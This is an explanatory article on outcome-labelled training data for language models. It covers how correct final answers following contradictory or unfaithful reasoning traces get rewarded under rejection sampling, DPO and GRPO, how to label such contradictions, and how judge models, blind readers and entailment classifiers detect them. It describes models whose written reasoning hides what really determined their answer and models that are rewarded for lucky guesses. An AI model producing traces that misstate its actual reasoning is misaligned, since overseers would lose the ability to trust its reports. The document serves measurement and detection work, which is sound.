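# Correct answers with contradictory reasoning in outcome-labelled training data

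## How a contradictory trace earns a reward

Large language models usually work through a problem in writing before they answer it. This written working is called the trace, or chain of thought. A grader checks only the final answer that follows, such as a number in a box, an option letter or a verdict. Developers train models on very large numbers of responses, and since nobody can read all the traces, they often label each response by its final answer alone. In an example from *Prioritizing the Best* by Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), a model reaches X = −11 in the trace and then writes 10 in the box. The reference answer is 10, so the response counts as a success in training.

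The implied answer of that trace, meaning the answer it supports when read by itself, is −11. A trace is contradictory when its implied answer differs from its final answer. The same grader also misses two other faults. One is a flawed argument that happens to reach the right answer and so matches the boxed answer. The other is a trace that omits what actually determined the answer. Neither has to contain a contradiction, and a method that finds one of these three faults may miss the others.

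Jia and colleagues write a response as a pair y = (z, a), where z is the trace and a the final answer. With a* for the reference answer, the reward is

$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \text{ matches } a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on z. A label of this kind is an outcome label.

Developers have good reasons to label solutions by their final answers. A program can compare two numbers millions of times with little compute, whereas grading the steps of an argument requires people or another model, and both make mistakes. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the training algorithm GRPO, puts the share of wrong annotations in PRM800K, a dataset of solutions that trained annotators labelled step by step, at about 20%.

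### Three pipelines that use the label

In the simplest pipeline, the model writes several responses to each question, a program discards those with a wrong final answer, and the developers fine-tune the model on the rest, training it to reproduce those texts token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, count STaR and rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT) among the methods that filter this way. They also warn that selecting by outcome can let through responses that have wrong steps but a right final answer. A contradictory response that passes the filter becomes an example for the model to imitate. A response with sound reasoning and a slip in the last line is discarded, which wastes the sound reasoning but does not teach the model to avoid such reasoning.

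Preference training does teach avoidance. It works on preference pairs, two responses to one prompt with one marked chosen and the other rejected. In the original form of the method, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced under the initials DPO, people did the choosing. For reasoning tasks a program can do it: it takes a response with a right final answer as the chosen one, y⁺, and a response with a wrong final answer as the rejected one, y⁻. For a prompt x, the loss on one pair is

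$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, π_ref is the probability under a frozen reference copy, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how far the model may move from the reference. Lowering the loss makes the chosen response more likely, relative to the reference, than the rejected one. Both probabilities cover the full text of the response, including the trace.

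The worst case here is a preference pair in which the chosen trace is contradictory and the rejected trace is sound except for a slip at the end. The loss then favours reasoning that supports the wrong answer over reasoning that supports the right one. Such a pair may even count for more than other pairs. The gradient in *Direct Preference Optimization* gives extra weight to pairs that the model still ranks contrary to their labels, and a pair that conflicts with all the others is likely to be one of these.

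Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built a pipeline of this type in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, checking the final answer but not the reasoning steps. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, they sampled 30 solutions for each of about 7,500 training problems and formed ten pairs per problem, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. After four rounds, the accuracy of Llama-2-70B-Chat had risen from 55.6% to 81.6%, so labels based only on the final answer can improve a model's answers. Plain DPO rewards only the gap between the two responses, and in their runs the probability of the chosen response fell during training even as the gap widened. They therefore added a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. Accuracy after one round was 73.1% with this term, against 61.8% with plain DPO. The term also directly raises the probability of a contradictory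 trace when the chosen response contains one.

In each new round, the latest model writes the responses for the next set of pairs. *LegalDrill* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning in small models, describes this loop as a way to improve reasoning. If one round strengthens a habit, that habit will appear more often in the next round's responses.

The third pipeline is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model answers, a program checks the final answer and returns the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model at once. GRPO is a common choice of algorithm. An older method, PPO, needs a second network to estimate how much reward to expect on a question. GRPO does without it by sampling a group of G responses to the same question and comparing each with the group's average. The result is the advantage of response i:

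$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - m}{d}$$

Here r_i is the reward of response i, m is the mean of the group's G rewards, and d is their standard deviation.

A positive advantage makes the tokens of that response more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Training keeps these changes small by limiting how much credit a single update can collect and by penalizing departures from a reference model. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question and scored them with a learned reward model trained on correctness judgements. Many later versions drop the learned model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives a formulation in which the reward is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise.

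### One group worked by hand

Suppose a model writes eight responses, the group size that Jia and colleagues use, to a question whose answer is 10. Four final answers are right. One of those four follows a contradictory trace, and one of the four wrong answers follows a trace that correctly derived 10.

| Response | Trace leads to | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 10 | 10 | 1 | +1 |
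| 4 (contradictory, rewarded) | −11 | 10 | 1 | +1 |
| 5 (contradictory, punished) | 10 | −11 | 0 | −1 |
| 6, 7, 8 | a wrong value | the same wrong value | 0 | −1 |

The rewards add up to 4, so the mean is 0.5. Every reward lies exactly 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is 0.5 too. A correct response gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. Response 4 earns precisely what responses 1 to 3 earn. (These round numbers assume a standard deviation that divides by G, as in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026). Software that divides by G − 1 gives ±0.94, with the same equality between responses.)

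The even split makes this a mild case. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) notes that with rewards of 0 and 1, the advantage depends only on the fraction q of the group that is correct. It is √((1 − q)/q) for a correct response and −√(q/(1 − q)) for a wrong one. If response 4 had been the only correct one of the eight, its advantage would have been +2.65, against −0.38 for each of the others. A contradictory trace that reaches the right answer by luck therefore gets a much larger advantage on a hard question than on an easy one. On an easy question, the danger is that sound reasoning is heavily penalised. If seven responses are right and the eighth reasons soundly but makes a mistake in the last line, the eighth gets −2.65. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

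The advantage is one number per response, and GRPO applies it to every token. In a 500-token response with a 10-token final answer, the trace makes up 98% of the tokens that receive the credit. The original algorithm averages over the tokens of each response first. A newer version averages over all tokens in the group, so long responses weigh more. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that this version is now widespread in the standard software libraries. Both versions treat trace tokens and answer tokens the same way.

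What this does to responses 4 and 5 is easier to see if one splits the probability of a response into two factors:

$$\pi(z, a \mid x) = \pi(z \mid x) \cdot \pi(a \mid x, z)$$

The first factor is the probability of writing the trace, and the second is the probability of writing the answer given that trace. For response 4, the update raises both, so the model becomes more likely to derive −11 and more likely to write 10 after deriving it. The second change directly trains the model to disregard the trace. In *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that the update here reinforces the shortcut that produced the right letter, such as a preference for a certain option position or a visual cue unrelated to the argument.

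For response 5, the update lowers both factors. Making −11 less likely after a derivation of 10 is desirable, but lowering the first factor is harmful because it makes a sound derivation less likely on account of a later slip. Huang and colleagues expect a model trained this way to drift towards shorter, hedged traces. This is plausible, since a trace that doesn't commit to a result cannot contradict its answer, but it is an inference from the form of the update.

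The two mismatches in the table weaken the link between trace and answer across the group. The four traces that lead to 10 have advantages of +1, +1, +1 and −1, which average +0.5. The other four have advantages of +1, −1, −1 and −1, which average −0.5. If every final answer had followed its trace, the averages would have been +1 and −1, so the two mismatches halved the difference between the averages, from 2 to 1.

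More generally, let p be the probability that a right final answer follows a sound trace, and g the probability that one follows an unsound trace. The model gains p − g by writing a sound trace. Contradictory traces that end in a right answer raise g, and slips after sound reasoning lower p. If p and g were equal, the reward would carry no information about whether the trace was sound. As long as p is well above g, outcome rewards favour sound reasoning on average, which is the best argument for them. This leaves open whether the gap persists as training continues. Jia and colleagues found that contradictions became more common during outcome-only training.

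### Why a small set of possible answers makes it worse

The size of g depends heavily on how many answers there are to choose from. A model whose reasoning has failed can still guess, and if there are n equally likely answers, it will be right with probability 1/n. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* that correct and incorrect reasoning can both lead to a right answer, and that a reward for accuracy alone treats them the same. The share of rewarded responses with bad reasoning is then the probability of reasoning badly and answering correctly, divided by the total probability of answering correctly.

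Suppose that half of all traces are sound and always lead to the right answer, and that the other half end in a blind guess among n options. The last column of the table below covers contradictions in the strict sense, where the trace supports one particular wrong answer but the model picks its final answer at random from the other n − 1 options. The column gives the probability that this pick is right, which is 1/(n − 1).

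| Possible answers | Blind guess is right | Share of rewarded responses that are guesses | Departure from a wrong implied answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 20% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If a question has only two possible answers and the trace supports the wrong one, a final answer that contradicts the trace must be correct, so it earns the reward. With a thousand possible answers, a contradictory final answer would almost never be correct by chance. In the X = −11 example, if the question was open-ended, a blind guess was unlikely to produce 10. The model more likely reached that number by some other route that its trace does not show.

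Real models do not guess purely at random. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) models the chance of success after incorrect reasoning as a mixture of random guessing among n options, with success rate 1/n and weight λ, and a systematic preference s for the correct option over the wrong ones, with weight 1 − λ. If λ is 0.5 and s is 0.6, the chance with four options is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.6, or about 43%. Implausible wrong options raise s, so the chance can be close to 50% even with four options.

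Wang and colleagues assume that sound traces always lead to the right answer (p = 1), and they tested this. They took 100 correctly reasoned solutions per benchmark, cut off the final answer, and had the model complete each one four more times. The model gave an average of 1.0 to 1.1 different answers per solution, so it nearly always repeated itself. But the test used only responses that had already reached the right answer, so it was unlikely to catch many slips. On one video benchmark, Huang and colleagues found correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer in 18.4% of responses from Video-R1-7B, a model trained with GRPO, so p can be well below 1 in multiple choice.

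Wang and colleagues tested the effect of answer format directly on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems. Training on the multiple-choice version raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, while training on the same problems as open questions raised it by 12.0. They attribute the gap to lucky guesses that earned full reward, and they show examples of wrong rationales followed by the right letter. Some of the gap may instead arise because multiple-choice scores probably start higher and leave less room to improve. Wang and colleagues also cut traces short at various points and had the model continue from there. Continuations from the same beginning often led to different options. This is expected early in a trace, but when it happens late, it suggests that the written reasoning had not determined the answer.

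*Gazal-R1* (2025) reports cases in which a medical model, trained with GRPO entirely on multiple-choice questions, reached the correct letter through illogical or factually wrong reasoning. It gives no rate. The description covers more than contradictions, because a false medical argument may well agree with the letter it ends on.

Multiple choice is still popular, especially for training on images and video. Huang and colleagues list its advantages as reliable evaluation, cheap labels and a yes-or-no reward that needs no external grader. Some dataset builders screen for it. *Big-Math* (2025), a collection of mathematics problems for reinforcement learning, uses filters to detect multiple-choice, true/false and yes/no questions. Rewriting such questions as open-ended ones removes most of the lucky guesses, but *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* argues that it also discards the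 wrong options, which people wrote to catch typical errors and which make useful negative examples.

Some tasks have no open-ended version. A generative reward model, for example, writes a critique of two responses and then states which is better, A or B. If the critique favours the worse response but the verdict contradicts it, the verdict is correct, so an outcome label always rewards both the critique and the verdict.

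## Deciding what counts as a contradiction

A trace that derives −11 but gives 10 as its boxed answer is easy to label as a contradiction. Many traces are harder to label because they name one result and later replace it, leave two options open, or stop before reaching any result. Two teams that treat these cases differently can report inconsistency rates a factor of two apart for the same thousand responses, so a team should write down its labelling rule before counting.

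One workable rule is to treat the last conclusion in the trace, excluding any that is later withdrawn, as the implied answer. The annotator puts this conclusion and the final answer into the same form and compares them without considering the reference answer. The correctness of the final answer is labelled separately.

### Four cells and the rates built on them

Together the two labels sort responses into four cells. Both Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, a study of models that reason about images, and Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, a study of reasoning in six languages, use this scheme. Here it is with invented counts for 1,000 responses:

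| | Consistent | Inconsistent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answer | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| Wrong final answer | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| Total | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

Five rates follow from these counts. The names of the third and fourth come from Jia and colleagues.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right answers / all responses | 60% |
| Inconsistency rate | inconsistent responses / all responses | 26% |
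| Correct-but-inconsistent rate | right but inconsistent / all responses | 10% |
| Reliability-conditioned accuracy | accuracy − correct-but-inconsistent rate | 50% |
| Rewarded-contradiction share | right but inconsistent / right answers | 16.7% |

For outcome-labelled data, the rewarded-contradiction share is the most direct measure because its denominator includes only responses labelled correct. The correct-but-inconsistent rate equals accuracy times this share, so a weak model can have a low rate just because it is seldom right. If only 300 of the 1,000 answers were right and 50 of those were inconsistent, the rate would be 5%, half the figure in the table, but the share would still be 16.7%. The inconsistency rate also includes wrong answers, which matter in preference training but not once they have been filtered out.

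Reliability-conditioned accuracy has different names in other papers. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) call it "Acc⁺" in *CLARITY*, where they train models on legal and medical exam questions. *AutoRubric* (2025) has a "strict accuracy" judge that makes the same comparison between the conclusion of the reasoning and the final answer. Cao and colleagues also report "ConsAcc", which sounds similar but measures accuracy among the consistent responses only, here 500 / 740, or 67.6%. A model that is consistent on only a few easy questions can score very well on ConsAcc.

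### Faults that look like contradictions

In each row below, the question is how many pens are in 12 boxes of 7, and the final answer, 84, is correct.

| Case | The trace | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | "12 × 7 = 74, so there are 74 pens." | contradictory |
| Corrected error | "12 × 7 = 74. No, 70 + 14 = 84." | consistent |
| Wrong step, same answer | "14 boxes of 6 pens make 84." | consistent but flawed |
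| Clash inside the trace | "There are 11 boxes. 12 boxes times 7 is 84." | consistent but flawed |
| Gap in the argument | "The total is clearly 84." | consistent but thin |
| Hidden cause | A sound calculation of 84, though the model really chose it because it was option B and B had been right in every example | consistent but unfaithful |
| No conclusion | "We need the number of boxes and the pens in each." | inconclusive |

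When Jia and colleagues inspected their judge model's mistakes, they found a recurring problem with responses that gave a provisional answer early and later replaced it with only a brief correction. People took the later answer as the conclusion, but the judge sometimes used the earlier one and marked the response inconsistent.

Silent corrections are harder still to classify. Suppose the question adds 16 loose pens and the trace reads "12 × 7 = 74. Adding 16 gives 100." The stated conclusion of 100 is right, but the written steps give 90. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, call this a restoration error and class it as unfaithful, because the model must have reached its answer by some process other than the written one. Under the rule above, the trace is consistent. A team could instead judge traces by what their steps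 entail, but its annotators would then have to check every calculation, and the count would mix contradictions with arithmetic slips. If the trace had concluded "90 pens" and only the final answer were 100, it would be contradictory under either rule. It is unclear how much this matters. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes silent corrections as frequent in multi-step mathematics, where models draw on memorised knowledge. Arcuschin and colleagues found them only where the questions had probably been in the training data.

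Studies of flawed reasoning measure errors rather than contradictions. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), annotators judged the final answer and the reasoning separately and marked the earliest false step, even if the trace later corrected it. They did not count an omitted derivation as an error. By that standard, the corrected error in the table counts as a fault but the gap does not. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) checks for step errors only in responses with correct answers, and it counts a question as coherent if at least one of those responses has no errors. A question that a model answers correctly five times therefore counts as coherent even if four of the traces contain errors. Neither paper's figure can be used as an inconsistency rate.

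A consistency check cannot detect a hidden cause of the model's answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes an experiment in which researchers reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and the traces were misleading about how the model was reasoning. A trace that gives coherent reasons for B and ends in B contains no contradiction, whatever made the model choose B. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) calls such a trace post-hoc reasoning, because the model constructs the steps to justify an answer already fixed. Its other category, the spurious reasoning chain, has steps that look coherent but lack a real causal link to the question or the answer. A contradictory trace could belong to that category.

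A contradiction shows that the model returned something other than its stated conclusion, but the reason may be a simple mistake. In an illustration from *TrAC* (2026), the trace correctly derives x = 10, but the model returns 8 because it miscopied an intermediate value, without any hidden reasoning.

*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) confusingly uses "faithfulness" to mean agreement between the trace and the final answer. A drop in that measure means more inconsistency, but it doesn't show whether hidden causes influenced the answer.

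### What the published taxonomies add

*Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection* (2023), by Liu, Sanyal and colleagues, examined reasoning that does not support the model's answer. One of its test sets came from WinoBias, which tests for gender stereotypes in how models interpret pronouns. Two thirds of the self-contradictory cases in that set belonged to a type that came mostly from incomplete reasoning, which means many of these cases were closer to missing reasoning than to conflicting statements. Human annotators reached an average F1 score of only 0.667 on the same set (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect), so such a broad category is evidently hard to apply, even for people.

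Lin and colleagues divide inconsistency by what the trace does with the options:

- **Over-exclusion:** the trace rejects every option, and the final answer picks one anyway.
- **Over-selection:** the trace accepts several options, say A, B and D, and the final answer contains only some of them.
- **Dissociated answer:** the trace settles on one option, and the final answer is an unrelated one.

A dissociated answer is a contradiction in any format. Whether the other two are contradictions depends on whether the question allows several correct options. If it does, a trace that marks A, B and D as correct implies a definite answer, and a final answer of A contradicts it. If only one option can be correct, the same trace hasn't settled on an answer and is better called inconclusive.

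Negation can make these types hard to tell apart. In an example from Cao and colleagues, the question asks which of five buildings *cannot* be made by moving one cube. The trace's conclusion is that none of the five can be made, and the final answer is A. This is over-selection, because every building that cannot be made is a correct choice, so all five options would be correct under the trace's conclusion. It can look like over-exclusion because the conclusion is worded as a rejection of all five buildings.

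Ovalle and colleagues built their taxonomy by having two annotators read about 100 traces and group the faults they saw into eight kinds plus "other": illogical leaps, logical contradictions, multiple answers, conflicting facts, unsupported claims, ambiguous facts, language or translation errors, and irrelevant content. These are mostly reasons why a trace fails to support an answer, so they help more with diagnosing contradictions than with counting them. The study's labelling procedure is more useful for counting. Annotators saw each trace without its final answer and picked the option it supported, or "inconclusive". They reached a kappa of 0.7 on this task (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.39 when they judged whether the reasoning was logically coherent. A team will therefore get more consistent labels by asking annotators which answer a trace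 supports than by asking whether its reasoning is coherent.

The most detailed exclusion rules come from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, who study multimodal models that can answer either directly or after a stretch of thinking. Their judge must point to two specific passages about the same object, under the same conditions, that cannot both be true and that the response has not withdrawn. Such a pair may consist of two final answers, two properties of one object, two values of one quantity, or a derivation and a final answer. Only the last of these is a contradiction in the sense used here. Their example is a derivation that finds x = 3 and confirms it by substitution, followed by a final answer of x = 5. The rubric excludes:

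- statements that the response later corrects or abandons;
- hedges such as "possibly" or "more likely";
- results that hold under different assumptions or from different viewpoints;
- answers that are simply wrong;
- restatements and unit conversions.

These exclusions and the requirement for two quotable passages apply well to traces, but the label itself does not, because Wang, Wang and colleagues judge only the text shown to the user and ignore any separate reasoning channel. If deliberation leaks into the visible text, they attribute clashes within it to the leak and do not count them as contradictions.

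### Traces that reach no conclusion

Suppose 140 of the 260 inconsistent responses in the invented data are in fact inconclusive, 40 with a right final answer and 100 with a wrong one. A team can count these 140 as inconsistent, keep them in the total without counting them as inconsistent, or remove them from the data.

| Treatment of inconclusive traces | Inconsistency rate | Correct-but-inconsistent rate | Reliability-conditioned accuracy | Rewarded-contradiction share |
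|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as inconsistent | 26% | 10% | 50% | 16.7% |
| Keep in the total only | 12% | 6% | 54% | 10% |
| Remove | 14% | 7% | 58% | 10.7% |

Cao and colleagues count inconclusive traces as inconsistent. In training, Lin and colleagues penalise a trace without clear judgements on the options as much as a mismatch. Jia and colleagues let the judge abstain when the model has not given a valid answer, and they do not count abstentions as inconsistent. In their breakdown by question type, they divide by all questions, so an abstention affects the rate in the same way as a consistent response. It is unclear how Ovalle and colleagues treat inconclusive traces. Their definition of an unsupported answer includes these traces, but their automated count keeps only cases in which "the model" returned a letter from A to D. If "the model" means the judge, which could also choose E for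 "unknown", the count left out the inconclusive traces.

The choice of what counts as a contradiction can dominate a result. Cao and colleagues report an inconsistency rate of 100% for a model with 2 billion parameters on PuzzleVQA, a set of visual pattern puzzles, although 51% of its final answers were right. The model is unlikely to have contradicted itself every time. In their instructions to the judge, they warn that the reasoning on these puzzles is often short and may never name an option, so most of these traces were probably inconclusive.

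The same paper gives two incompatible inconsistency rates for a larger model on MathVision, a mathematics benchmark. The main results give 15.8%, but the breakdown by consistency and correctness gives 1.48% inconsistent and right and 59.24% inconsistent and wrong, or about 61% in total. The paper's accuracy figures support the higher rate, at least as a share of all responses. Accuracy was 12.99% overall and 27.22% among consistent responses, so at most 12.99 / 27.22, or about 48%, of all responses were consistent. The lower rate most likely leaves out responses without a usable conclusion or answer, but the paper does not explain the difference.

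The safest practice is to report inconclusive traces in a separate column, so that readers can calculate the rates under any of the three treatments.

### Putting both answers into the same form

Traces tend to discuss the content of an option, while the final answer is often just a letter. In another case from Cao and colleagues, a trace concludes that a kangaroo is in the square and the triangle but not in the circle, and the final answer is B. B was the right answer, but it contradicts the trace because option B reads "in the circle and in the square but not in the triangle". An annotator therefore has to replace letters with their content before comparing the answer with the trace. This fails when the options are pictures. Jia and colleagues found that a judge without access to the image could wrongly report a mismatch when the trace described one of the pictures and the final answer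 was "C". Such questions need a judge that can see the image, or they should be left out of the count.

Sometimes the trace arrives at a value that is not among the options. If it derives 37 and the choices are 30, 35 and 40, the model may choose 35. Jia and colleagues list this nearest-choice guess among the common patterns in multiple choice. The trace is contradictory under the rule because the values differ. It should still get a separate tag, since a misprinted option would produce the same pattern. On open questions, Jia and colleagues more often saw a model derive one result and then box a different number, count or endpoint. If a trace finds the interval from 2 to 7 and the extracted answer is 7, someone should check that the extraction program did not cut the answer short.

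Differences in form should not count as contradictions. Jia and colleagues ignore missing units and changes of number format, and one metre is the same answer as 100 centimetres. But if the standard is too lenient, real contradictions go unnoticed. For the pattern puzzles, Cao and colleagues' judge had to treat "orange" and "light orange" as different answers.

Rounding needs a fixed tolerance. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* warns in its annotation rules that 0.18 does not necessarily agree with a reference value of 0.175, since the unrounded value could be 0.1745, which rounds to 0.17. Suppose a trace derives 0.175, and the final answer and the reference are both 0.18. If the grader would also have accepted 0.175, it makes little sense to call the response contradictory. Using the same rule to match the trace to the final answer and the final answer to the reference avoids this problem.

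Graders can also make mistakes when comparing an answer with the reference. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compares two language-model graders on 2,800 physics answers that an automatic matcher had rejected. The more lenient grader accepted 440 answers that the stricter one rejected, and the stricter one accepted 55 that the more lenient one rejected, so they disagreed on almost 18%. For these answers, the choice of grader determines whether a response goes in the "right" or "wrong" row of the four-cell table, which can change the rewarded-contradiction share even if every consistency label stays the same. For existing training data, the rows should use the verdicts of the grader that assigned the rewards, even when those verdicts are wrong.

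## Detecting contradictions and checking the detector

A person can apply the labelling rule to a few hundred traces, but a training run produces hundreds of thousands, so a program has to do most of the work. Detectors differ mainly in how they get at the implied answer:

- A judge model looks for it in the trace with the final answer in view.
- A blind reader looks for it without seeing the final answer.
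- An entailment classifier skips it and scores how well the trace supports the final answer.
- A re-answering test has the model, or a close copy of it, answer again from the same trace.

The response that derives X = −11 and boxes 10 is a useful test case for all four.

### Judge models

Cao and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 label about 719,000 responses. They prompted it to extract the value the trace concludes with, then the value inside the answer tag, and then give a verdict: Yes if the two match after normalisation, No if they differ, and None if either is missing. For the test case, the correct output is −11, 10 and No. GPT-5 also records whether each value is among the options, which makes nearest-choice guesses easy to find later. The prompt includes worked examples for each dataset, and rules for negation and for yes-or-no questions that the trace answers only implicitly.

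Jia and colleagues use much the same steps and sensibly keep them separate so that someone can audit each decision. Other teams ask only for a verdict. Huang and colleagues have GPT-4o-mini judge directly whether the answer is consistent with the trace. *GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that reason about video, uses GPT-4.1 to judge whether the reasoning sufficiently supports the answer. A verdict alone leaves no record of what the judge took the conclusion to be. "Sufficiently supports" is also a stricter test than agreement, because a thin argument can fail it without contradicting the answer.

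The judge's prompt should not include the reference answer. A judge given the answer 10 may find a 10 somewhere in the trace and mistake it for the conclusion. Cao and colleagues included the reference answer in an early version of their evaluation prompt, then removed it to prevent leakage. Their final version also tells the judge not to guess the correct answer from outside knowledge.

Small differences in a prompt's wording can change the verdict on a response. If a trace derives 37 when the options are 30, 35 and 40, but the final answer is 35, a model given Cao and colleagues' prompt for training data copies the 37 and returns No. Their prompt for benchmarks allows only a listed option as a conclusion, so the model returns None. They count both verdicts as inconsistent, so their inconsistency rate doesn't change, but a team that reports inconclusive traces separately would get different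 figures from the two prompts.

A judge model requires one call to a large model per response, and each call must process the whole trace. This is affordable for a one-off audit but expensive inside a training loop. When Cao and colleagues tried GPT-4o-mini as a judge during training, they limited the comparison to one model and one dataset because of the cost.

The usual errors are the two kinds of false flag that Jia and colleagues found by hand, which occur when the judge overlooks a late correction or when the options appear only in the picture. The judge can also fail to flag a different kind of trace. Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write flawed student solutions that end in a given wrong answer. In one, the model correctly finds that a package held 10 spoons, then adds an unmotivated step, "10 − 6 = 4", to reach the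 required 4. They call this pattern "correct-then-fudge". A model trained with outcome-only rewards could do the reverse by deriving a wrong answer of −11, inventing a step that turns it into the correct answer of 10, and boxing 10. A judge that only compares the last conclusion with the boxed answer would pass this response because the two match.

Judges also vary from one call to the next. Jia and colleagues sampled 500 prompts with eight responses each and had a judge score all the responses four times. When the judge scored each response separately on a scale from 0 to 1, the mean variance between repeats was 0.026 (a standard deviation of about 0.16). The judge was scoring reasoning quality at a sampling temperature of 0.7, and a yes-or-no comparison at temperature 0 should be steadier. Running the judge twice on a sample is still worthwhile before interpreting a difference of a point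 or two.

### Blind readers

A judge that sees the final answer may read an ambiguous trace as supporting that answer. Ovalle and colleagues avoid this by deleting the final answer first. Their automated reader, Llama 4 Scout, gets the question, the options and the shortened trace. For each option, the reader notes whether the trace mentions and supports it, and then picks A to D, or E for "unknown". A program compares the pick with the deleted answer. In one trace, for a question about World Bank figures, the conclusion was that 40% or 55% would be a reasonable choice but more data was needed, and the reader correctly returned E.

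In another of their examples, the reader plainly misread the trace. The question asks where population growth has been fastest. The trace rejects option A (Africa has the lowest economic growth) and chooses D (Africa's growth is steady). The reader marked both options as supported and returned A. With D as the final answer, this error makes a consistent response look contradictory.

This method needs about the same resources as a judge model, plus any preparation of the text. Ovalle and colleagues first translated all non-English traces into English. A native speaker checked 30 of the Spanish translations and found errors in two. Most translation errors probably don't change a trace's conclusion, but the inconsistency rates for Spanish were only 1.7% to 4.2%, so even a few changed conclusions would noticeably affect them.

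A more serious problem is that a blind reader has to follow a bad argument to its wrong conclusion, and strong models tend to correct the argument instead. Ikram and colleagues measured this on MathDial, a set of tutoring examples with written-out student errors. They hid the final answer of each flawed solution, told the model to continue the student's logic without fixing it, and checked which answer it gave. The test set has 587 examples.

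| Reader | Student's own wrong answer | Correct answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, instructions only | 21.6% | 70.4% | 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, instructions only | 40.0% | 34.4% | 25.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort, five examples | 61.7% | 22.3% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned for the task | 70.2% | 4.6% | 25.2% |

Five worked examples raised Opus 4.6 only to 25.7%. The best reader was a 3-billion-parameter model that Ikram and colleagues had fine-tuned on 2,220 examples. So replacing an old blind reader with a newer, more capable model may make the detector worse.

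Repairing traces makes a blind reader understate contradictions among right answers and overstate them among wrong ones. In the test case, a reader that repairs the derivation arrives at 10, which agrees with the box, so the reader misses the contradiction. If the model had derived −11 and also boxed −11, the same repair would produce a mismatch and a false flag. Ovalle and colleagues did find far more inconsistency among wrong answers (10.9% against 1.4% for Llama 4 Scout's own English responses), and repair could account for part of that gap.

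Repair probably does not account for all of it. Continuing a solution that stops short is harder than finding a stated conclusion, so repair should be rarer when the trace explicitly says "X = −11". Asking the reader to quote the sentence that contains the conclusion is an easy precaution.

Deleting only the answer tag leaves in any closing line such as "so the answer is B", and the reader can copy the letter without looking at the argument. If that line is deleted too, the reader may have to work out the last step, which makes them more likely to correct errors in the reasoning. Under the rule that treats the last conclusion as the implied answer, only the tag should be deleted.

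### Entailment classifiers

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Small models trained to recognise this relation can serve as detectors that need little compute. Cao and colleagues use the question and trace together as the first text (the premise) and the sentence "The final answer is: …" as the second (the hypothesis). For the test case, the classifier should give a low probability that a derivation of −11 supports "The final answer is: 10". Including the question lets the classifier match an option letter to its content, if the options are given as text.

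They built it from ModernBERT-large, a compact text encoder. From the corpus that GPT-5 had labelled, they drew about 90,000 examples, balancing the sample by dataset, label and stage of training. They trained on 80% of these and tested on the rest. Overall accuracy was 87.3%, with large differences between domains:

| Source of test examples | Number | Accuracy | Consistent traces passed | Inconsistent traces caught |
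|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 10,014 | 81.0% | 86.1% | 75.7% |
| Visual puzzles | 6,037 | 97.3% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Spatial questions | 2,036 | 89.2% | 91.1% | 87.4% |

These figures all measure agreement with GPT-5, so the classifier has presumably learned GPT-5's mistakes as well. The "inconsistent" class also includes inconclusive traces, which may explain the high score on puzzles. Puzzle reasoning is often short and names no option, and a missing conclusion is probably easier to spot than a wrong one. In mathematics, the classifier has to distinguish, for example, a derivation of 12 from a derivation of 21, and it misses almost a quarter of the inconsistent cases.

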